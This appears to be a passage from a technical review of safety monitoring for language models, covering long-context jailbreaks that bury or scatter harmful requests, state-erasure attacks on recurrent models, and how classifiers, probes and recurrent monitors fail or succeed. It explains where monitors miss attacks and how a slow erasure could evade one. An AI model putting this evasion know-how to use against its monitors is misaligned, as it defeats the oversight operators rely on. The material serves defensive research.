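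Bonetto capped the largest decay factor, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to show that small factors cause forgetting. A cap of 0.99 in a single layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, and a cap of 0.50 reduced it to zero. The drop at 0.99 is too large to fit this explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, models with an average factor of 0.95 or more answer over 80% of questions correctly, so a cap of 0.99 should do little damage. Either the task depends on a few tokens with factors extremely close to 1, or the cap disrupts the model in some other way.

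The paper also derives an upper limit on how long a state can retain old content. For a decay factor of 0.98, it puts this limit at 1.17 million tokens, about a thousand times the distance over which the model could recall anything. This figure looks like a mistake, though Bonetto presents the gap as the normal difference between a theoretical ceiling and practice. For a factor of 0.99, which means slower fading, the paper gives a limit of about 1,150 tokens, so the limit for 0.98 should be roughly half that. Putting the paper's own values into its formula gives about 600 tokens if the old state and the accumulated new input have similar strength.

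A further theorem shows that for any monitor that checks only a model's output, some input can collapse the state without raising an alarm. The theorem doesn't establish that such inputs are common or easy to find.

An operator would have to calibrate SpectralGuard separately for each model. By default, it raises an alarm when its reading falls below 0.30, but harmless prompts averaged 0.29 in the hybrid model Zamba2, so the default would flag normal use. With a threshold chosen for Zamba2, its F1 score was 0.891.

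A patient attacker could also erase the state slowly, without using small decay factors. Sixty-six tokens at 0.9 remove about as much old content as six at 0.32, and 0.9 is close to the normal average in the layer that the one-layer version watches. Bonetto recognises the danger of slow attacks and suggests a longer monitoring window. A monitor could also multiply the decay factors together from a chosen point, such as the end of the developer's instructions, and raise an alarm when the product becomes too small. This would detect both slow and fast erasure, but it would also raise alarms over ordinary forgetting in long prompts.

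### Why detection does not bring the memory back

Both detectors can prevent some damage if they act early enough. CLASP can block a document before it reaches the main model. SpectralGuard's basic procedure checks each token's decay factor before the model updates its state, so it can reject the token. The full version needs statistics from a stretch of text, and the state may already have changed by the time those are available.

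An alarm can't restore content that the model has already erased. A sudden drop in the decay factors shows where the model erased its state, and perhaps how much of it, but not what the state held before. The drop would be the same whether the lost content was a safety instruction, a harmful request or a page of small talk. It might not indicate an attack at all, because Mamba can also clear its state at the boundary between two documents.

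To recover the lost content, the operator needs a record from before the erasure, such as a saved copy of the state. The operator could restore the last copy made before the suspicious passage and have the model reread the rest of the prompt without that passage. If there is no copy, the model would have to reread the transcript from the beginning.

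## Finding a small harmful part in a long prompt

Rereading the transcript after an erasure gives an operator the complete prompt, but a monitor can still miss harmful content in it. The cause is often dilution, in which a harmful signal weakens as its share of the context shrinks. Chat models, safety classifiers and probes have all missed harmful content in long texts that they could read in full.

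### Hidden and scattered requests

The simplest attack of this kind surrounds one harmful request with a long, innocent text. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 80 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each fulfilled 23.7% of the requests without the added text. With it, the Llama model fulfilled 58.8% and the Qwen model 42.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, going from 23% to 29%. Mistral-7B refused less often as the text grew, but the attack's success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the model became worse at carrying out the request.

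The attack worked best with the request at the start of the prompt. A loss of information can't easily explain this, because the filler that follows leaves the request's cache entries unchanged. A probe on those entries should have scored them about the same as the request alone. The filler changed how the model responded afterwards. Shah and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text draws attention away from the request, and that safety training rarely includes such a request followed by thousands of harmless words. Filler on an unrelated subject had much less effect.

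A prompt can also have a harmful aim that no single part of it states. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments each, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through the text of a book and ended the prompt with a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The table gives the average share of safe responses from 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

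| How the prompt contains the request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments that depend on each other | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Scattering the request caused most of the drop in safe responses, and the book text added another 12 to 15 points. A response counted as safe unless it completely fulfilled the harmful aim, so some "safe" responses were failed attempts to help.

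When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b worked out the aim in at least 95% of cases at 64,000 tokens. With harmful requests of the same length, only 40% to 53% of its responses were safe. The model evidently used the scattered information to answer, but often didn't use it to refuse. More computation helped GPT-oss-120b, which at 64,000 tokens gave safe responses 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. These figures describe the models' own behaviour, and an outside monitor might do better or worse, but it would also have to infer the aim from the scattered pieces before it could recognise the harm.

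### What dilution does to safety classifiers

Many operators run a safety classifier, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested how well such classifiers handle long inputs. They took short labelled texts from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia articles to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers flagged, fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. (The paper counts 15 classifiers, but two of them appear twice, in a strict and a loose setting. The averages leave out the loose versions, which would lower them to 73% and 23%.)

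| Classifier | Recall at 250 words | At 4,000 words | At 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 14.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |

The classifiers differ so much that a collapse on long text can't be inevitable. At the longest length, the scoring program couldn't read about 40% of WildGuard's outputs, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which accounts for some of its misses. An operator could treat an unreadable verdict as an alarm instead, but this would cause more false alarms.

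Adding Wikipedia text lengthens the input and also dilutes the harmful part. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu padded other inputs with copies of the unsafe text instead. Recall still fell from 85% to 68%, so length alone causes some loss, but dilution accounts for most of the loss in the main test.

In another experiment, six of the classifiers were given only the unsafe part of inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When given an equal amount of filler instead, the classifiers still flagged 24% of inputs. Some of the correct flags on full inputs may therefore have had little to do with the unsafe part.

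These six classifiers use full attention, so their own caches had an entry for every token of the unsafe text. They gave it too little weight. At the token where each classifier makes its decision, the share of attention going to the unsafe part was three to five times smaller at 32,000 words than at 250. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if the classifier recognises the harmful tokens equally well at both lengths. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens each match the query strongly enough to get 148 times the weight of a filler token (148 is $e^5$, so their match score is higher by 5). With 150 filler tokens, the harmful part receives

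$$\frac{100 \times 148}{100 \times 148 + 150} \approx 99\%$$

of the attention. With 32,000 filler tokens, it receives about 32%. The match hasn't changed, but the filler's tiny weights add up.

Lower attention to the unsafe part correlated with a weaker preference for the verdict "unsafe", even after the researchers controlled for length. Attention is probably only part of the cause, though. When the researchers took the 5% of attention heads that most consistently singled out unsafe text and multiplied their attention to it by eight, recall rose by only 6.4 points.

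The classifiers found unsafe text more easily near the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. They also did about two to four points better when the filler was on the same subject as the unsafe text. Both results are good news for defenders, because Shah and colleagues' attack on chat models worked best when the request came at the start and the text around it was related, conditions that apparently make detection slightly easier.

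### Checking the text in chunks

Cutting a long text into short chunks and checking each one separately makes the harmful part a larger share of the text being checked. Chen, Wu and Hu tried chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if the classifier flagged any chunk. Their full method chooses the chunk size based on the text's length and skips chunking where it didn't help in earlier tests. On prompts made with Shah and colleagues' attack, the six classifiers' average recall rose from 65% to 81%.

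On many-shot jailbreaks, chunking raised average recall from 73.6% to 100%. Much of that gain came from one classifier. Without chunking, the fake conversation disrupted the format of its answers, and 88% of them were unreadable. The other five classifiers already averaged 86%. Dilution is a poor explanation for the remaining misses, since harmful examples fill a many-shot prompt from beginning to end. Yet average recall without chunking fell from 93% in the shortest group of these prompts to 39% in the longest. Length itself, or the examples' influence on the classifier's output, must have contributed.

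Neither test set contained harmless prompts, so recall of 100% doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. Each extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. On the main benchmark, with 32,000 words of text, the classifiers flagged 35% of harmless inputs when using 512-word chunks and 75% when using 64-word chunks. The method that adapts the chunk size had a false-alarm rate of 29% across all lengths, compared with 17% without chunking.

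Ordinary documents could produce more false alarms, because the researchers had screened the Wikipedia filler beforehand and removed every passage that any of several classifiers flagged. If errors in different chunks are independent, the figures for 512-word chunks imply that each added filler chunk caused a false alarm only about 0.4% of the time. If the rate were 2%, 64 chunks would produce at least one false alarm in 73% of harmless documents.

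Chunking also discards context. A classifier that sees one chunk of a novel may flag a threat that is clearly fictional in light of the previous page. It can also miss a harmful request whose fragments are scattered across chunks, because each chunk may look innocent, or a request that uses a code word defined 10,000 words earlier. Overlapping chunks can fix the problem when a boundary cuts a harmful passage in two, but not when the harmful parts are far apart. Chunking should catch a many-shot attack whose examples are openly harmful, but it may miss one built from mild examples that only matter as a pattern, such as yes-or-no answers about personality.

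### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token faces a similar choice, since the operator needs one verdict for the whole prompt. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum of the scores. A moving average updates a running value at each token. With a decay factor of 0.99, the update is

$$m_j = 0.99\, m_{j-1} + 0.01\, s_j.$$

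Learned attention takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on each token's internal vector $x_j$ and a query $q$ learned in training:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j s_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot x_i)}.$$

Some probes skip the combining step. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a last-token method, in which the probe reads only the final token's vector and so depends on whatever the model has carried forward to that point.

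Suppose 200 consecutive tokens in a 100,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0.01. The mean is 0.012, barely above the 0.010 of a harmless prompt. The moving average climbs to 0.87 by the end of the harmful part, falls to 0.016 after another 500 tokens, and is back at 0.01 long before the prompt ends. An operator who reads only the final value will miss the harmful part, just as a recurrent state can lose an early request as it fades. Recording the highest value so far solves the problem and requires storing only one extra number.

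The table adds two other invented prompts of the same length. The many-shot prompt alternates between runs of 50 tokens that score 1 and runs of 50 that score 0.01. The scattered prompt has ten widely separated fragments of 20 tokens each, and these tokens score only 0.1. Learned attention gives each token that scores 1 a weight 148 times that of any other token.

| Rule | One harmful passage | Many-shot | Scattered fragments |
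|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.012 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Learned attention | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Moving average, final value | 0.01 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Moving average, highest value | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The mean is good enough for the many-shot prompt, where it stays at 0.5 however many examples there are. It would be lower if the attack were padded with innocent text, or if harmful questions looked less harmful as examples accumulated, as one earlier experiment found. Learned attention does much better than the mean on the single passage, but long prompts dilute it, just as they dilute a classifier's attention. If the prompt had only 1,000 tokens, with the same 200 harmful ones, learned attention's score would be 0.97 instead of 0.24.

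The highest moving average misses harmful passages that are too short. With this decay factor, the average reaches 0.5 only after 68 consecutive tokens with a score of 1. The maximum token score catches even a single harmful token, but a single error also causes a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 100,000 tokens.

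None of these rules helps much with the scattered fragments, because no token has a high score. A probe may have the best chance of detecting the harm at the final question or in the answer, where the model combines the fragments. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that models often work out the aim, but no one has tested whether a probe could detect harm at that point.

### Google's probes for Gemini

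Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared such rules on real prompts at Google DeepMind. Their probes use vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding entire codebases to short requests.

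| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum for each attention head, added up | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Learned attention in short windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
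| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean missed nearly everything, as expected from the worked example. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that learned attention raises too many alarms on long inputs, but their results show the reverse.) The moving average here has a decay factor of 0.5, so it reflects only the last few tokens and behaves much like a maximum.

The researchers selected for further work a design that applies learned attention within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result. Text outside a window can't dilute what is inside it, and averaging within the window smooths out some stray errors. Variants of this design missed between zero and about 5% of the long attacks. The variant that missed none flagged 6.5% of the long harmless prompts.

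Training on enough long prompts also made ordinary learned attention work on them. But the saved vectors were too large to fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

Part of the failure on long prompts may come from the thresholds, which the researchers chose on short prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts would have caught more attacks. Lowering it is of limited use for the mean, because the threshold would have to separate values as close as 0.012 and 0.010, and ordinary variation between harmless prompts could easily exceed that difference.

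No design was best on every measure. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The design that used the highest moving average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of prompts were passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has used the findings in deploying probes on Gemini.

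Rules that look for a peak suit harm that is concentrated in one place. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, which is a more diffuse target. On text of ordinary length, learned attention, the mean and a related weighted average did best. The maximum was less reliable, and the last-token method did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the label often depends on the whole conversation. An operator who wants to catch both hidden requests and general signs of danger may need to run two rules on the same token scores, which adds almost no computation, and set the thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate acceptable.

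### Monitors with a recurrent state of their own

Harm that builds up over a conversation calls for a monitor that can connect one turn with another. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, at the security company Highflame, gave their monitor a recurrent state for this purpose. A small language model turns each of the user's messages into a vector, and a recurrent network then updates its state:

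$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is new content computed from the latest message and the old state, and $z_t$ is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. This update has the same form as Mamba's simplest update, but it runs once per turn instead of once per token. At a gate value of 0.05, about 8% of the first message's contribution would survive 49 updates, the length of the longest test conversation. The final classifier also receives the latest message's vector directly, so the monitor can notice an openly harmful request without relying on the state.

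A recurrent monitor has an advantage over a recurrent chat model of the same size because its gates learn from labelled attacks to keep signs of harm, rather than whatever helps a chat model continue the text.

On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other detectors. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 83% of attacks and flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Four of the other detectors were language models that could read the entire conversation. Three of them did better when they saw only the last five turns, and the fourth did equally well. Llama Guard 4, for example, improved from 0.42 to 0.51. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution.

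It is less clear that the recurrent state explains DeepContext's lead. The researchers didn't test their system without the recurrent part, and they trained it on about 437,000 conversations, some from the same collections as the test. DeepContext also came first on a benchmark of single messages, where the state holds nothing from earlier turns, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the next best system. The harmless conversations came mostly from different sources than the attacks and were shorter, with a median of four turns instead of seven, so the system may have used length and style to identify attacks.

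The test also doesn't show how DeepContext would handle a very long prompt. If a user pastes in a 100,000-token document as one message, the recurrent state receives a single summary vector for all of it. Whether information about a small harmful part reaches the state then depends on the language model that produces the vector.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, used a recurrent classifier for another purpose, to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter its verdict. The classifier reads token vectors $u_t$ into a state with a fixed linear rule, $x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t$, and bases its verdict on the final state. Suppose that an attacker can shift every number in every token vector by up to $\delta$. If $r_t$ is the largest resulting change in any number of the state, then

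$$r_t \le \lVert A \rVert\, r_{t-1} + \delta \lVert B \rVert,$$

where $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and $\lVert B \rVert$ is the same for $B$. If $\lVert A \rVert$ is below 1, the old change shrinks at each step and the total never exceeds $\delta \lVert B \rVert / (1 - \lVert A \rVert)$, however long the text. This is the contraction condition. The verdict is certain if a change of that size can't push the score across the threshold.

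Training a small classifier to meet the condition raised the share of texts with a guaranteed verdict from 41% to 59%. However, the guarantee applies only to a toy model with a state of eight numbers and texts of at most 64 tokens, and it covers only changes to a word's vector that are smaller than a typical typo would cause.

The condition also limits memory, because it makes everything else in the prompt fade at least as fast as an attacker's small changes. With $\lVert A \rVert = 0.9$, a token retains less than 0.003% of its effect on the state after 100 more tokens. Even at 0.999, about the value in the trained toy model, less than 0.005% remains after 10,000. A classifier of this kind that classified a long prompt by its final state would be very stable, partly because the beginning of the prompt would have almost no effect on that state.

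The proof doesn't apply to Thapliyal's jailbreak detector, which is a larger model. It reads only the fixed vectors that Mamba-130M assigns to individual tokens, without running any of Mamba's layers. It caught about 99% of harmful requests on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, but a linear classifier on the average of the same vectors did at least as well. Word choice alone may be enough to separate these test sets. Replacing words one at a time defeated the detector in 93% of cases when the attacker could see only its score, and in every case when the attacker had its weights.

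The detector averages its outputs over all the tokens of the prompt rather than relying on its final state. A harmful request early in the prompt therefore still affects the result, but in a long prompt the other tokens would dilute its effect.

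## Models with both memories, and the case for reading the transcript instead

Most of the experiments on recurrent memory used models with no attention layers, but many models now in production are hybrids, with several recurrent layers for each attention layer. Their operators could monitor either memory or both. They usually have the transcript too, so they may not need to read either memory.

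### How much attention current hybrids keep

Hybrids combine the two kinds of layer in different ways. Jamba interleaves them, while Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in the same block. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. The mixture-of-experts layers process each token separately. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the models have only "a select few" attention layers because the cache grows with the text. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer. The table counts only the layers that move information between tokens.

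| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45 | 15 | 25% |

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the layer counts for Nano, and Qwen's model card gives the layout of Qwen3.5. The counts in the other two rows are calculated on the assumption that each Mamba-2 layer comes with one mixture-of-experts layer, as in Nano. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a total of 88 layers and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 108. *ReplaySSM* gives their ratios of recurrent to attention layers as 5:1 and 4:1, respectively.

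*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a newer model that keeps attention in one layer out of four, because a finite state can hardly reproduce attention's exact retrieval of individual tokens. In the team's comparison, a hybrid of this kind averaged 53.8 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, while a full-attention model of the same size and training averaged 49.9. Developers may therefore choose hybrids for quality as well as speed.

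Late in its training, the newer model switches to sparse attention, in which each token attends only to the blocks of earlier text that a small scoring network ranks highest. The cache still has to hold every block, because a later token may need a different one. A monitor could therefore read entries that the model skips.

### The two memories at 128,000 tokens

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the dimensions needed to calculate the size of both memories. Each of the six attention layers stores two keys and two values per token, with 128 numbers in each. Each of the 23 Mamba-2 layers has 64 heads, each with a state of 64 by 128 numbers. The table assumes 16 bits per number for the cache and 32 for the state, as in the uncompressed Nemotron 3 Ultra. It leaves out the small buffer for Mamba-2's short convolution.

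| Record of the prompt | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | 128,000 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 128 = 393,216,000 | 750 MiB |
| Recurrent state | 23 × 64 × 64 × 128 = 12,058,624 | 46 MiB |
| Transcript, at four bytes per token | 128,000 | 0.5 MiB |

Nano's attention cache is 16 times as large as its recurrent state, even though the cache takes up only 6 KiB per token, compared with 320 KiB in Pythia-2.8B.

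On shorter prompts, the state is larger than the cache. Nano's cache becomes larger than its state at about 7,900 tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers say that a 32-bit state is larger than an 8-bit cache up to 64,000 tokens in that model. The compressed version they released stores the state at 16 bits, which should move the crossover to about 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a many-shot attack with 256 examples.

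Saved copies of the state also take more memory relative to the cache in a hybrid. A copy every thousand tokens takes little memory next to a cache like Pythia's, but in Nano, 128 such copies would take 5.75 GiB, nearly eight times as much as the entire cache.

### Why a few attention layers still cover every token

Each attention layer stores an entry for every token, no matter how many of the other layers are recurrent. Removing attention layers means entries are stored at fewer depths, but each remaining attention layer still covers the whole prompt.

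In the reconstruction experiments on transformers, one layer's entries were enough to recover almost all of a prompt. No one appears to have repeated these experiments on a hybrid. Each token's entry in one Nano layer has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits, far more than it takes to identify a token. Reconstruction could take more work on a hybrid, though. In Qwen3.5, the first attention layer comes after three recurrent layers, so even its entries depend on earlier text. An adversary would need to use the slower left-to-right search and run the recurrent layers as part of it.

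### What a monitor misses if it reads only one memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each memory contributes in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had a model read some text, kept only its attention cache or only its recurrent state, and then asked it a question.

With only the cache, the models retained 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list. With only the state, accuracy fell to zero, even when the lists were short. The result was the opposite for instructions about how to answer. When the text told the models to answer in a particular language, they did so 70% to 80% as often as normal with only the state, and about 1% of the time with only the cache. In one example, a model with only the cache correctly named French as the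 requested language but greeted the user in English.

Models are not trained with one memory deleted, which could explain some of these failures. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text, in the language requested in the second.

So a monitor that reads only the cache could find the developer's instructions intact in a model that no longer follows them. This would fit Jamba's behaviour in the state-poisoning experiments, where its recall stayed almost perfect but injected instructions succeeded more often. But no one appears to have tried the swap on Jamba.

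A monitor that questions the model with only the state available risks a different mistake, which is accepting a false report of something that wasn't in the text. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models often said that "sleep" had been on it. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the cache, they rejected both. An investigator who relied on the state might be told that a user had mentioned a weapon when the conversation had only touched on related subjects.

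The zero for lookup shows how these models answer, but it doesn't show that the state is empty. Afendulev and colleagues didn't train probes, and they acknowledge that either memory may contain information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Purely recurrent models do recall some details, but a hybrid may never learn to look things up in its state because the cache is always available.

It is unclear whether the pattern in a many-shot attack would be carried mainly by the state or the attention cache. The language experiment suggests that the state carries a general manner of answering. But in the function-vector experiments on Hymba and Zamba2, what the models learned from examples acted mainly through attention. Researchers could test this by combining the cache from a prompt with 256 harmful examples and the state from one with 256 harmless examples, and then the reverse. If the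 model complied only when the state came from the harmful prompt, a cache monitor would have access to evidence of the attack but not to the part of memory that makes it work.

### What serving systems keep

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. A server can process this prefix once and reuse the result. An attention cache allows this without extra work, but a recurrent model overwrites its state at each new token. The server therefore has to keep a separate copy for reuse, as SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Recurrent state* explains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes saving a copy at regular intervals for this purpose.

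A monitor could use the regular copies to look back at earlier points in a prompt, but operators have a strong reason to keep few of them, to save memory. SemiAnalysis reports that in one deployment of Qwen3.5-397B, reducing the allocation to about one state per active request freed around 76 GiB.

*ReplaySSM* stores something closer to an attention cache for a short stretch of text. While the model generates its answer, the server keeps a saved copy of an earlier state unchanged and adds each new token's key, value and gate value to a buffer. To get the current state, the server shrinks the saved copy by the total decay since it was saved and adds each buffered token's contribution, shrunk by the decay since that token. It can also compute the layer's output without building the current state. When the buffer is full, the server merges its contents into the saved copy and empties the buffer.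 The method gives the same output as ordinary generation, apart from rounding.

A monitor could use the buffer to reconstruct the state at any token since the last merge, but this covers very little text. By the write-up's calculation of memory traffic, with heads the size of Nemotron's, loading about 85 buffered tokens moves as much data as the state update it replaces, so a longer buffer would be pointless. The buffer also holds tokens from the answer, not from the prompt, which the model has already compressed into the saved state.

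Servers also round the state to save memory. The errors can build up because the server normally rounds the whole state again at every token, whereas it can round a cache entry just once. In tests on Nemotron 3 Super, storing the state in an 8-bit floating-point format with ordinary rounding reduced accuracy by 4.7% on average. Saving the state only every eighth token, and recomputing it in between, cut the loss to 0.5%. An 8-bit integer format that rounds up or down at random, so that errors tend to cancel, did not measurably reduce accuracy. With random rounding, however, two runs on the same text can end in slightly different states, so a probe has to tolerate the difference.

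Some operators process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. For a hybrid model, they have to send both the recurrent state and the attention cache to the second group, and the transfer is a convenient time for a monitor to inspect the two together. If someone alters a stored memory after the model has processed the prompt, activations recorded earlier will not show the change.

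### The case for the transcript

An operator could object that monitoring either memory is unnecessary, because the transcript is complete and takes up half a mebibyte, compared with 750 for Nano's cache. People can read the transcript, and the same text classifier can check transcripts from a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid. By the data processing inequality, neither memory can contain information about the prompt that isn't in the transcript. Anyone with the exact text and the model's weights can also rebuild either memory, apart from small numerical differences, by running the model again.

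One argument for reading memory is that it takes less compute than reading the transcript. A linear probe on one layer of Nano multiplies 2,688 numbers by its weights at each token. The model uses 3.2 billion parameters per token, about 1.2 million times as many, and a second language model that reads the transcript could use as many again. This is a good reason to run a probe while the model reads the prompt, but it doesn't justify storing the cache or the state afterwards. The probe may also need help from a language model. Google's most accurate arrangement for Gemini still passed about 8% of prompts to one.

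Another reason to read the memory instead is that the operator may have deleted the transcript, for privacy or to comply with a retention rule. But an attention cache is nearly a copy of the text for anyone who has the model, so deleting the transcript while keeping the cache removes very little information. A recurrent state reveals less, but it still retains parts of the text. An operator who wants to respect the deletion could keep only a probe's score for each conversation, but would then lose the ability to answer new questions later, which was the main reason for keeping the memory.

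A model may also draw conclusions that the text doesn't state, as when Mamba-2's state pointed to Seattle in a prompt that mentioned only the Space Needle. A text monitor would have to infer the same thing, and might have even more trouble telling why the model gave a particular answer.

### How much the original computations add

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this last argument. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the person who wrote each one was in the wrong. The user's message hinted at which answer the user favoured, and the models had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning.

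The researchers also ran every prompt without the hint. They kept the cases in which the model's answer agreed with the hint, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. The transcript doesn't show this, because the model gives the same letter either way.

Each monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. It switched on only after the conversation had ended, so it had to work from the cache that the unmodified model had produced. A question at the end asked whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The researchers trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation:

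- **Paraphrase.** Another model reworded the user's text.
- **Single message.** The wording stayed the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside one user message.
- **Announced replay.** The wording and the turns stayed the same, but a system prompt told the model that this was a replay.

All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. The table gives their average AUROC over five training runs, along with results for two simpler methods. One asked the model the same question without training an adapter. The other used only the margin by which the model had preferred its answer to the alternative.

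| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor on paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor on single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on announced replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

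The monitors on the original conversation did best with all four models, but their lead over the best altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the 95% confidence interval for that lead included zero. Training made a much larger difference than access to the original computations, since the untrained models also had the original conversation but scored only 0.64 to 0.80.

In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change that came with a planted note claiming human approval. With Qwen3-14B, the monitor scored 0.94 on the original and 0.93 on the best altered version. With Gemma-4-12B, it scored 0.80 and 0.79. The answer margin scored 0.82 on Gemma, a lead that could be due to chance, but only 0.56 on Qwen, so saving one number per answer is not a dependable substitute for a trained monitor.

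The original computations were often more useful in cases where rewording the prompt changed whether the hint made a difference. These made up 172 of the 985 test cases for Qwen3-14B, on average. All the methods did worse on them, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. An operator who cares most about decisions that could easily have gone the other way may gain more from the original computations than the averages suggest.

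An operator can get nearly all of this advantage without storing the memory, by keeping the exact tokens, including the formatting and the system prompt, and running them through the model again later. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the "original" cache this way. In a check on Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on rebuilt caches did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones.

The exception is information that was never in the text. In a preliminary test, the researchers added a fixed vector to the model's activations with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, and the monitors learned to identify the sign, which no transcript could reveal. An operator who suspects that somebody has tampered with the computation itself therefore needs a record of the original run.

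All the trained monitors in the study read the model's own activations, so the study doesn't directly test whether a separate text classifier would do better or worse than a monitor that reads the model's memory. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent work in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over text-only predictors.

The inputs were also short, limited to 4,096 tokens in the first task and 6,144 in the second, and the models rely on attention. Saving computation would be a stronger reason to use the live cache on a prompt of 128,000 tokens, because an adapter that continues from the cache processes only the monitor's question, while a replay processes the whole prompt again.

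An adapter that starts from a purely recurrent model's final state can't recover what the state has lost. If the operator replays the transcript instead, they can put the monitor's question before it, an order that improved recall in the phone-book tests. This advantage may justify the extra computation.
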